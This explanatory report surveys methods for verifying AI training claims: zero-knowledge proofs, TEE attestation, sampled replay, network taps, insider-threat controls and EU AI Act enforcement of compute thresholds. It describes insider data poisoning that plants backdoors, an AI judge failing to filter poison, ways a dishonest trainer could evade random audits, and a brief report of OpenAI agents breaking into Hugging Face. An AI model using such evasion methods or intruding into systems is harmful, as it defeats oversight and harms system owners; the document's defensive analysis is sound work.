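Tan and colleagues responded by ignoring the training process and proving something about the final weights. Their method needs a convex loss, which means roughly that the error has a single valley with no false bottoms. At the best possible weights $w^*$ for dataset $D$, the gradient of the loss $L_D$ is zero. If the loss also includes the common penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, the gradient must grow by at least $\lambda$ for every unit of distance from $w^*$. Hence

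$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L_D(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

The prover computes one gradient over the whole dataset and proves that it is small. Nobody has to know $w^*$, and the proof does not depend on the number of training steps. The verifier learns that the model lies within a stated distance of the optimal model for $D$, whatever seeds or extra data the developer used during training. The experiments covered two simple kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines. Some neural networks can also be recast as convex problems, but the ordinary loss of a large language model is not convex, so the bound does not apply.

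Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to ordinary neural networks by proving the value of a metric called directional sharpness, which measures how steady a model's loss stays under repeated small changes to its weights. The proof for VGG-11 took under 90 minutes. It does not cover the link between the metric's value and the model's quality, which rests on experiments and on theory with simplifying assumptions.

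Liang and colleagues also left out the training data. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first fixes a measure, such as the average error in predicting the next word, and a range of acceptable values. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the committed model's value on those texts. This takes one forward pass through the network, with no backward pass or optimizer.

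The proving times are 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Each figure is the sum of operations timed separately on synthetic inputs of 512 tokens (word fragments), so it indicates feasibility more than the speed of a finished system. The proof also applies to a fixed-point copy of the model, which may behave slightly differently from the deployed one.

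The "PoT" in the name stands for proof of training, but the statement being proved includes no dataset or training step, so a developer who had stolen the weights could prove it just as well. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. The certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know how a model performs, but does little for a copyright holder.

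The differences are clearest for the five claims that a developer might make about model M, dataset D and procedure P:

| Claim | Process proof of every step | Optimum vicinity | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used all of D | Yes, if the batch rule covers all of D | Only that M is close to the best fit for D | No |
| Nothing from outside D went in | Yes, from the committed starting weights onwards | Only that outside data left M close to that fit | No |
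| Training followed P | Yes | No | No |
| Under $10^{25}$ operations | Yes for the proved run, leaving out abandoned runs and earlier training | No | No |
| No further training | Yes, for a copy that matches $c_T$ | Only that a matching copy has not changed since the commitment | Only that a matching copy has not changed since the commitment |

### A design for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, returned to proving the process, but with random checks in place of a proof of every step. Nobody has built the system yet. Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers. The protocol has four stages:

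1. **Commit.** The trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification. The specification describes one training step in full, down to the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and stays secret. The trainer then proves one complete step on examples that the verifier picks at random, which shows that the specification matches a computation its GPUs can perform.
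2. **Record.** At every step the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer, and the trainer adds these hashes to a public chain. Meanwhile a tap, a device on the network cables, hashes the messages between servers.
3. **Draw.** The verifier committed to a random audit seed before training began. It now signs the end of the chain and only afterwards reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries that the trainer must open.
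4. **Prove.** The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns the chosen step and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program checks the results against the earlier hashes and recomputes the chosen entries.

To check one number in the output of a matrix multiplication, the program opens the row of inputs and the column of weights that produced it. It multiplies and adds them in the specified order, rounding as the GPU does, and compares the answer with the committed output. For the activation function that follows, it looks up the result in a table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. If the GPU then sent that result to another server, the same 16 bits must appear at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

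Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check each matrix product $C = AB$ by recomputing $k$ = 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the usual sampling formula gives a chance of about $10^{-20}$ of missing them all. A well-known shortcut is to pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which almost always exposes a wrong $C$ in exact arithmetic. They don't use it because the two sides round at different points in the GPU's arithmetic, so a correct $C$ fails too.

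That number is a little misleading on its own, since it applies to one matrix product in a step the verifier has chosen to open. Over the whole run, detection depends far more on which steps are opened. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier opens 1,000, the cheating goes undetected with probability $0.99^{1000}$, about $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$. If only one of 100,000 steps is false, the same check misses it 99% of the time. Small changes inside a step are also hard to find. When 0.01% of the entries are false, 4,605 draws miss them 63% of the time.

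When the specification is secret, a verifier who sees only its hash learns that training followed some fixed procedure, but not which one. The design therefore lets the trainer commit in advance to public limits, for example on the total number of operations, and each proof checks a running total against the limit. A bigger gap is that the basic design does not show where the starting weights came from, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave to a later extension.

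### Whether anyone has proved backpropagation

In the overview of their open problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong. Kaizen did it in 2024 with ten million. Their own literature review cites zkDL, which proved training for image networks with tens of millions, and VeriLoRA, which proved a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds. (VeriLoRA's method of fine-tuning trains only small matrices added to the model.)

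Their more detailed claim is narrower and holds up: no one has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The older systems prove training in exact arithmetic modulo a prime. This works if the developer trained that way, but a model trained normally on GPUs will have slightly different weights, and the difference grows over many steps.

Their goal is a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with at least a million parameters and gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. They call this the riskiest item on their list, since a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. The earlier results make such an obstacle less likely by showing that the structure of the backward pass is not a barrier, but exact rounding at scale has yet to be demonstrated.

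### Estimated cost and timeline

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2–10% to the cost of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of existing proof methods at roughly 500,000-fold. Most of the difference arises because their design checks only samples, so it does not provide the same assurance as those methods.

The largest part of the overhead comes from making the GPUs deterministic, so that a rerun gives identical bits. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for 8,192. The estimate for 405 billion parameters is extrapolated from these tests and depends on dividing the model among GPUs in a way that is easy to make deterministic. Another common method splits individual matrix multiplications. With that method, the existing deterministic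 settings reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89%, and the fix is a custom program that no one has written.

Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The suggested audit of a $100 million run costs $326,000, but it includes only ten full steps, along with thousands of smaller checks. Proving 500 to 1,000 full steps would give stronger assurance but cost $7–14 million.

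Storage limits the audit too. The plan allows for 81 terabytes, which holds the weights from the latest 100 steps. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The trainer must store all of them, be able to regenerate any step exactly from saved checkpoints, or let the verifier audit the run in short windows before the old weights are deleted.

A run of this size may also have 100 to 1,000 silent hardware bit errors, any of which could make an honest trainer fail a bit-exact check. If the verifier excuses such failures, a dishonest trainer can blame its own changes on the hardware.

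The timeline is also an estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Their 36-month schedule depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems and covers only the initial training of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every step. Mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres would need extensions. Much of today's most capable AI depends on at least one of these three.

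### Why the design needs a network tap

The developer supplies all the hashes in the public chain. The proofs show that the hashed values are consistent with each other, but not that the cluster under inspection produced them. Without an independent record, the developer could train a small, harmless model elsewhere, commit to every step and answer each challenge truthfully, while the main cluster trained something else on forbidden data. It could also invent some of the intermediate results and hope that the random checks miss them.

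Whether the first trick works depends on the claim. If the claim is only about where model M came from, the innocent run is useless to the developer, because its final weights do not match M. But if the claim is about what the machines did, such as how much computation they performed, the proofs about the innocent run can all be true while the claim is false.

The tap closes this gap for the cables it covers. When the communication software is fixed in advance, the inputs of each step determine exactly which messages the servers exchange, so a replay of a committed step must reproduce the messages that the tap hashed. The tap also counts the exchanges, which reveals extra training steps without any cryptography. It does not capture traffic between GPUs in the same server or any traffic in buildings where it is not installed.

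Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two versions. In the stronger one, the verifier owns a passive device and attaches it to the network. In the weaker one, a programmable network card already in the server does the hashing and attests to its own firmware, so the verifier must again trust the card's manufacturer and supply chain. They consider the verifier's own device necessary against well-resourced adversaries.

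Such a device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. There is not yet an open design that outsiders can inspect, or a stable way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model. The security analysis also assumes that nobody tampers with the tap and that its operator does not collude with the trainer. The verifier therefore has to control access to the tap and make sure that no cable between the servers bypasses it.

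## An AI developer checking its own staff

A developer's internal audit is the simplest setting for comparing the tools, because access to machines is easiest to control for the company that owns them. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its audit team must establish that the model was trained on the approved data and that all fine-tuning was recorded. The auditors may read the data, the code and the weights. The company wants a true answer, but individual employees might cheat. A company that lies as a whole is a problem for regulators.

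Insiders have an advantage in the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. An outsider can only plant text on the public web and hope that it survives filtering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that an insider can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them, and they think companies probably vet these smaller datasets less carefully. A few poisoned examples may be enough, since in an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

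### Ordinary controls

Most of the work falls to four controls that need neither special chips nor proofs.

**Signatures.** The data team signs the hash of the approved dataset, and the training system signs each checkpoint. Anyone who later swaps a file would need the private key to sign the replacement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a shared format in which one signature covers the hashes of the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its public NGC catalogue this way. Such a signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. Google (2025), which helped to develop the signing software, notes that users can rely on the signature only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. *The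 Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how an attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with valid signatures throughout.

The developer can keep an append-only log with one entry per training job. Each entry records the hashes of the starting model, the data, the code and the resulting model, along with the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Auditors trace the released model back through the log to the starting weights. If someone fine-tuned the model without logging the job, its hash won't match any logged output. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all the hashes, so the developer has to keep a copy in write-once storage or on machines that other people run.

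Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-person approval for changes to datasets and data filters. They also recommend it before deployment, when someone independent should confirm that the model being deployed matches an authorized checkpoint.

In a replay, the auditors rerun randomly chosen stretches of training on their own machines. This catches log entries that are complete and correctly signed but false. Replay depends on saved checkpoints, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that recording every step in full would create major storage bottlenecks.

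### The researcher

A researcher with permission to launch jobs could add records to the fine-tuning data, or run an extra round of fine-tuning and submit the result as the official model. They could also change the training code so that it hashes the approved data but trains on different data.

The ordinary controls handle most of this. Added records change the dataset's hash, and an extra round leaves a gap in the log. A second reviewer may notice the altered code. If not, a replay with clean code will give different weights for any false step the auditors sample.

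If the researcher helped assemble the dataset and poisoned it before approval, every hash will match and every replay will succeed. Attestation and cryptographic proofs won't detect the poison either. Reading the data may also not help. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even with an exact description of how the attack worked. The most useful evidence is a record of who contributed and edited each part of the dataset, which at least lets investigators trace the poison if the backdoor is discovered.

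### The administrator

An administrator with root access can read and change anything on an ordinary server. They could let the approved program start and then alter it in memory, or swap a data file after the program has hashed it. They could also copy the signing key and sign a doctored checkpoint. The log copy on other machines would reveal deleted entries. Replay on separate hardware would reveal a false step only if the auditors selected that step to check.

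With attestation, the auditors don't have to trust the administrator. Asad and Grunseid explain that inside a TEE, the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. This works only if the administrator can't log in to the protected virtual machine, so the approved software must not include a remote login for them.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system of this kind for language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. They assume an attacker who controls the host, the hypervisor and the disk. A large dataset has to stay on that disk, where the administrator can change it during training, and the program reads its records in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes every record as the program reads it and multiplies the results together:

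$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{n} h(d_{i_j},\, i_j) \pmod q$$

Here $d_{i_j}$ is the record read at the $j$-th draw, $i_j$ is its position in the dataset, $h$ turns the pair into a number and $q$ is a 2048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect $H$. Including the position stops the administrator from supplying record 7 when the program asks for record 12. A separate attested job links $H$ to the dataset's ordinary hash, which the data team signed.

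Training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes with these measurements and 401 without, an increase of 5.9%. When the dataset fitted into protected memory and needed hashing only once, the increase was about 0.01%. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. Producing the signed report takes almost no time. *ML Property Attestation using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early prototype for a small image classifier needed 514 seconds for training and 0.005 seconds for the attestation.

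The most useful feature for the audit is that a fine-tuning report contains the hashes of both the input and output models. The auditors can use these hashes to link the reports from the first training run to the release, much as they do with the log, but without relying on the administrator. PAL\*M's tests used a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

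### The technician and the approver

A data-centre technician can open the servers. PAL\*M, like the chip makers, excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so a technician with equipment like that used in TEE.fail might extract a key and forge a report for a training run that never happened.

The technician would have little chance of succeeding alone, because the forged report has to match the log and the approved dataset, and the doctored model has to reach the release process. A researcher's help makes the technician more dangerous, but the false training steps still will not replay correctly. The best evidence against the pair therefore comes from replaying those steps in another building and from records of who entered the server room.

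Attestation also depends on whoever approves the expected measurements. If that person accepts a training program with a hidden flaw, every report from it will be genuine but misleading. In *Laminator* (2024), an earlier system for attesting how a model was trained, Duddu and colleagues treat both the chip maker and certifiers as roots of trust. The certifiers vouch for facts that hardware cannot measure, such as where data came from. Within a company, the certifier may be a close colleague of the person who wrote the program.

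*Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking a model from data to deployment, keeps the expected values in a transparency log so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Somebody still has to read the program behind each value. A sensible rule would bar the people who write the training code from approving its measurement. The auditors can build the program themselves from the reviewed source code and compare its hash with the expected value.

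### The executive

An executive can order the audit team to sign, approve a false measurement, or tell both people in a two-person rule what to do, all without touching the machines. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews.

Technical evidence helps if the executive doesn't control all of it. If the company publishes the log's latest hash every day, nobody can rewrite last month's entries without causing a mismatch. But if the executive ordered false entries from the start, the log would still match the published hashes. Replay would expose the false entries if someone outside the executive's control runs it and reports the result.

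An employee ordered to sign a false audit needs legal protection more than better cryptography. Before SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI, became law, the state Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that protected employees who report critical risks or misstatements about how a developer manages them. That version also required anonymous internal reporting channels. Its protection would seem to cover reporting an order to sign a false audit if the audit was part of managing a critical risk, but less clearly if the audit concerned only, say, copyright.

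| Insider | What they could falsify | Evidence most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Fine-tuning data, training code, the model submitted for release | Dataset hash, gap in the log, replay; little exposes data poisoned before approval |
| Administrator | The running program, files on disk, signatures, local logs | Attestation, log copies elsewhere, replay on separate machines |
| Technician | Attestation reports, through a physical attack | Replay in another building, access records |
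| Executive | Approvals, expected measurements, the audit's conclusion | Published log hashes, independent replay, a protected whistleblower |

### Training Witnesses

Many clusters have no confidential GPUs. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma, in *Training Witnesses*, proposed a software substitute. A small program called the attestor runs next to the training job and keeps a signed record, the tape. For each training step:

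1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training procedure carries forward), together with a hash of the data batch.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It derives a random number from a secret and everything recorded so far. With a probability of 1%, this number selects the step for a check.
4. If so, it repeats the step from the saved inputs and compares the results.
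5. It signs the entry, derives the next signing key from a hash of the current one and discards the old key. Someone who steals a key later cannot work backwards to forge earlier entries.

The trainer has to commit to each step before learning whether the attestor will check it. Each draw is independent, so the trainer can't use past draws to predict later ones.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the result. A change that this fingerprint misses must affect many weights in the same row. Liu and Sharma tried to build such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint detected every altered model they report.

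Checks also need saved inputs, though not from every step. If saving the state costs $\gamma$, repeating a step costs $\epsilon$ and the attestor checks each step with probability $p$, then saving every $N$ steps costs on average

$$\frac{\gamma}{N} + \frac{\epsilon p (N-1)}{2}$$

per step, because a check has to start from the last save. This is lowest at about $N = \sqrt{2\gamma/(\epsilon p)}$. If saving costs as much as one training step and $p$ is 1%, that means saving every 14 steps.

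The experiments covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two GPUs, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long with the attestor as without it, and used at most 1.11 times the memory. With 1% checks, the system almost always detected data tampering extensive enough to poison a model.

That result depends on how the attacker spreads the tampering across training steps, and in these tests it was spread evenly. If 250 poisoned documents each spoil a different step, checking a random 1% of steps catches at least one with probability $1-0.99^{250}$, about 92%. If the attacker packs them into ten steps, the chance of escaping detection is about 90%. This calculation doesn't cover whether the backdoor would still take hold.

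The bigger weakness is that the attestor runs on the trainer's own machine. Its code is obfuscated, or scrambled to hide its keys and logic. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the attestor's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without breaking the tape. They call this an engineering assumption and describe a slower alternative that uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine. They also call their protection of the shared Python environment "best-effort".

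Obfuscation seems a reasonable defense against a researcher with a deadline. It is much weaker against an administrator, who can copy the attestor's memory and study it for months. The paper's threat model gives the attacker full user-level control but not root access. A company with older GPUs could use the design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, where a small CPU enclave holds the checking logic and tests the work of an untrusted GPU. Moving the attestor into such an enclave should remove most of the reliance on obfuscation, although the technician would then be a threat again.

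The tape does not establish where the starting weights came from, and the verifier needs access to those weights. An internal audit team can usually get that access.

### Published standards for insider threats

Developers have published some of their controls. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applies to more dangerous models, lists two-party authorization, change management and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. In the scaling policy behind these safeguards, Anthropic promised to mitigate basic insider risk but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also notes that leading developers have acknowledged that such insiders are beyond their current defences.

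Much of this security work aims to stop people from stealing weights. An insider who adds a fine-tuning run steals nothing, so limits on outgoing data would not stop them. Some newer rules do cover tampering. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorized modification by "internal or external parties". Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework counts deliberate, malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. These rules make tampering reportable, but a company still needs provenance records to discover it.

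### When a zero-knowledge proof is worth having

Duddu and colleagues chose TEEs over zero-knowledge proofs partly because of speed. They cite a proof system that took 72 seconds to train and prove one pass of logistic regression, a very simple classifier, over about 260,000 records. There is also little reason to spend extra computation hiding the weights when the auditors are allowed to see them anyway.

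A proof's soundness would still be useful, since neither the administrator nor the technician could forge one. But auditors get much of the same protection by replaying randomly chosen steps on their own machines, which takes about as much compute as the original steps did. A proof of every step would cover the steps that replay misses, but no one can yet produce one for a frontier model. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore add little to this audit.

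It is less clearly right if the company bars its auditors from the weights, which it has good reason to do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, and warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. The company could still let a TEE replay the steps and report to the auditors only whether the hashes match, as AFTUNE does for cloud customers. This takes far less compute than a proof, so a proof is worthwhile only if the auditors also distrust the people with physical access to the TEE.

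The case for proofs is stronger when outsiders will check the claim later. Replaying the training convinces the auditors who do it, but a customer or a court two years later would have only the auditors' signature, which an executive may have ordered. A Training Witnesses tape takes less computation to produce than a proof, and outsiders can check it, but they would have to trust that nobody at the company ever broke the attestor.

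The company can publish its commitments during training, keep the checkpoints, batches, random seeds and software, and later compute proofs only for the steps that someone disputes. If it publishes the commitments only after a dispute begins, it could have made up the whole training history to fit its claims.

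## A regulator checking a declared training run

Suppose a company claims that training its new model took $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, when it actually took three times as many. An internal audit team could assume that most of the company's records were accurate and look for the employee who had falsified one. A regulator can't assume that, because the chief executive may have ordered the lie, in which case the training logs are only the company's own evidence in its favour.

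Unlike an audit team, a regulator can also demand documents, send in outside experts and fine the company for a false answer. A technical check backed by those powers only has to make cheating unprofitable, which is much easier than making it impossible.

### What the company has to declare

According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in total. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Training above the threshold is legal, so a company has limited incentive to hide the true figure, since it would avoid only these extra duties and the scrutiny that comes with them.

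The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, and it keeps a public list of such models.

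A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the company in the example would probably lie by not notifying it. The Commission would then have to find its own reason to ask about the run.

The Commission can also change the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to $10^{26}$. The official text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets it at $10^{25}$.

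### Powers and fines in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems but not these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation that the EU AI Act requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or misleading. If the documents are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source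 code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how far that access can go. Examiners can be given access to the weights, the machines hosting the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the examiners do. This could help with random checks, because the company must not learn in advance which parts of a run the examiners will pick.

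The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines can follow intentional or negligent breaches of the rules, misleading answers and refusals to give access. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

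It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman raised this possibility publicly in September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

The Commission's powers are weakest on inspection. As JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explained before the amendment, the Commission had no direct power to interview staff or inspect premises except when acting as a market surveillance authority. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records, record staff's answers to questions and order a company to keep its data. But the AI Office can use these powers only to investigate AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, and not to enforce the rules on models.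 Officials can also enter only premises in the EU. The AI Office may use what it finds for the purposes of the whole Act, so evidence from a chatbot investigation might be used in a case about the model, but this seems an unreliable way to get the records of a training run in, say, Texas.

### What the law adds to the evidence

Documents that a company sends the Commission electronically in these proceedings need a qualified electronic signature. A company that gives one compute figure in March and a different one in June has therefore signed both, and at least one of them may be grounds for a fine.

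Some useful records come from other companies. Ansari notes that cloud providers already track chip-hours, hardware types and power draw for billing. If the developer rented its GPUs, the Commission can demand the invoices from it and compare them with the declared figure. Article 91 lets the Commission compel only the developer, so the cloud company would have to confirm the invoices voluntarily. A developer that owns its data centre has no such invoices.

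Employees can also expose a lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. They wrote mainly about agreements between states, but a company's employees can report similar things, including some that a hash can't reveal, such as a mislabelled dataset. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

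If each of $n$ people who know about the lie has an independent chance $r$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-r)^n$. With $r$ = 1%, a report is about 40% likely if fifty people know and 5% likely if five do. The chances are not really independent, because colleagues have the same fears and often hold stock options in the same company. Still, technical checks may make a report more likely by increasing the number of people needed to carry out the lie. Changing a number in a letter takes one or two people, while fabricating checkpoints, job logs and power records that all agree probably takes many more.

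### When the expected fine deters lying

Let $p$ be the probability that the Commission catches and fines the company, $F$ the fine and $G$ what the company gains by lying. For a company that cares only about money, lying is a bad bet if

$$p \times F > G$$

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover above that. The gains in these examples are invented:

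| Turnover | Maximum fine | Gain from lying | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €5 million | Above 33% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | Above 10% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €240 million | Above 80% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €500 million | Even certainty is not enough |

For the €30 million gain, a modest technical check is enough. If 1% of the recorded training steps are false, replaying 11 random steps has a 10.5% chance of finding a false one. Raising that chance to 95% requires replaying about 300 steps.

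That assumes the Commission always checks, always follows up and always imposes the maximum. In reality it has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine. Suppose instead that the AI Office examines one such company in four, its check exposes the lie 95% of the time, 60% of exposed lies end in a fine, and the fine is half the maximum. The expected fine is then

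$$0.25 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 \times €150\text{ million} \approx €21\text{ million}$$

which is less than the gain. Replacing the 95% check with a flawless cryptographic proof would add only about €1 million. Examining half of the companies instead of a quarter would double the expected fine and make lying unprofitable.

Withdrawal changes the calculation for large gains. If the company loses the whole gain when the Commission catches it, lying is unprofitable once $pF > (1-p)G$, or

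$$p > \frac{G}{F+G}$$

A 62.5% chance of being caught is now enough to deter the company from pursuing the €500 million gain, whereas the fine alone could never deter it. But withdrawal affects only future income, so the company may keep much of the benefit if it has already used its early launch to win customers or raise money.

### When deterrence fails

This calculation applies to companies that cheat to save money, and it works best when cheating saves little. Hiding the compute figure spares a company some compliance work and perhaps a delay. Lying about training data might protect it from copyright claims worth billions, which a fine of 3% of turnover may not outweigh. A company that believes a few months' lead will decide the whole market may not be deterred either. The executive who decides to lie may also earn a bonus from the launch, while any fine under Article 101 falls on the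 provider.

Enforcement can also be too weak. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office turns first to technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is a fairly quick start, but it doesn't show that the AI Office would notice a false compute figure. 高 reports that when two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the EU found out from a company blog post, and that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European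 Parliament, publicly criticised this.

Some companies are beyond the law's reach. A fine on worldwide turnover would have little effect on a developer with no assets or customers in the EU. And once a company has published its model's weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

### Testing the compute figure

A regulator can learn quite a lot from arithmetic before it replays anything. For an ordinary dense language model, training takes roughly

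$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. Examiners with access to the weights can count $N$. For a model with 100 billion parameters, $10^{25}$ operations corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, so a company that wants to appear below the threshold has to understate the tokens or hide an earlier stage of training.

The company could hide an earlier stage of training by presenting partly trained weights as the starting point. Examiners can check for this by testing those weights on ordinary text. A model with fresh random weights predicts the next token no better than chance, so better predictions mean the weights had already been trained.

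If the company instead leaves out two of every three steps, almost every recorded step is false, and one or two replays will expose the omission. If it puts the whole jump into a single step, random replay will almost certainly miss it. But the weights would then change far more across that step than across any other, and examiners can look for this by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, without repeating any training.

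None of this reveals a model that the company never mentioned. To look for one, the regulator can account for the chips. An NVIDIA H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at most in a common 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, a realistic rate for a large run, $10^{25}$ operations take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 7\text{ million chip-hours}$$

A company with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so a hidden run would take up 8% of them. With 100,000 H100s it would take up 0.8%, which could easily go unnoticed among failed jobs and idle time. The method therefore works worst for the largest companies, though they probably also have the least to gain from hiding one more model, because they already have to meet the duties for their other models.

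### Access without legal powers

If the law gives evaluators no right of access, they depend on the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release by agreement with the developers. Ansari notes that this approach leaves open how anyone would verify compliance if participation became contested. Such tests also show what a model does rather than how much computation was used to train it.

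Private evaluators are in a similar position. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting held by the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, reports that external evaluators often have tight resources and limited visibility into how developers build their models. Such an evaluator can vouch for its own test results, but not for a developer's compute figure.

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. It also required cloud companies to report very large computing clusters, a duty that the EU's Article 91 does not impose on them. A second US order revoked the first in January 2025. In Ansari's view, the first order showed that a government can run such a reporting system, but nobody tested whether the reports would stay accurate if companies tried to cheat.

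### Comparing the four checks

| Check | What the regulator learns | Main weakness against a dishonest company | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
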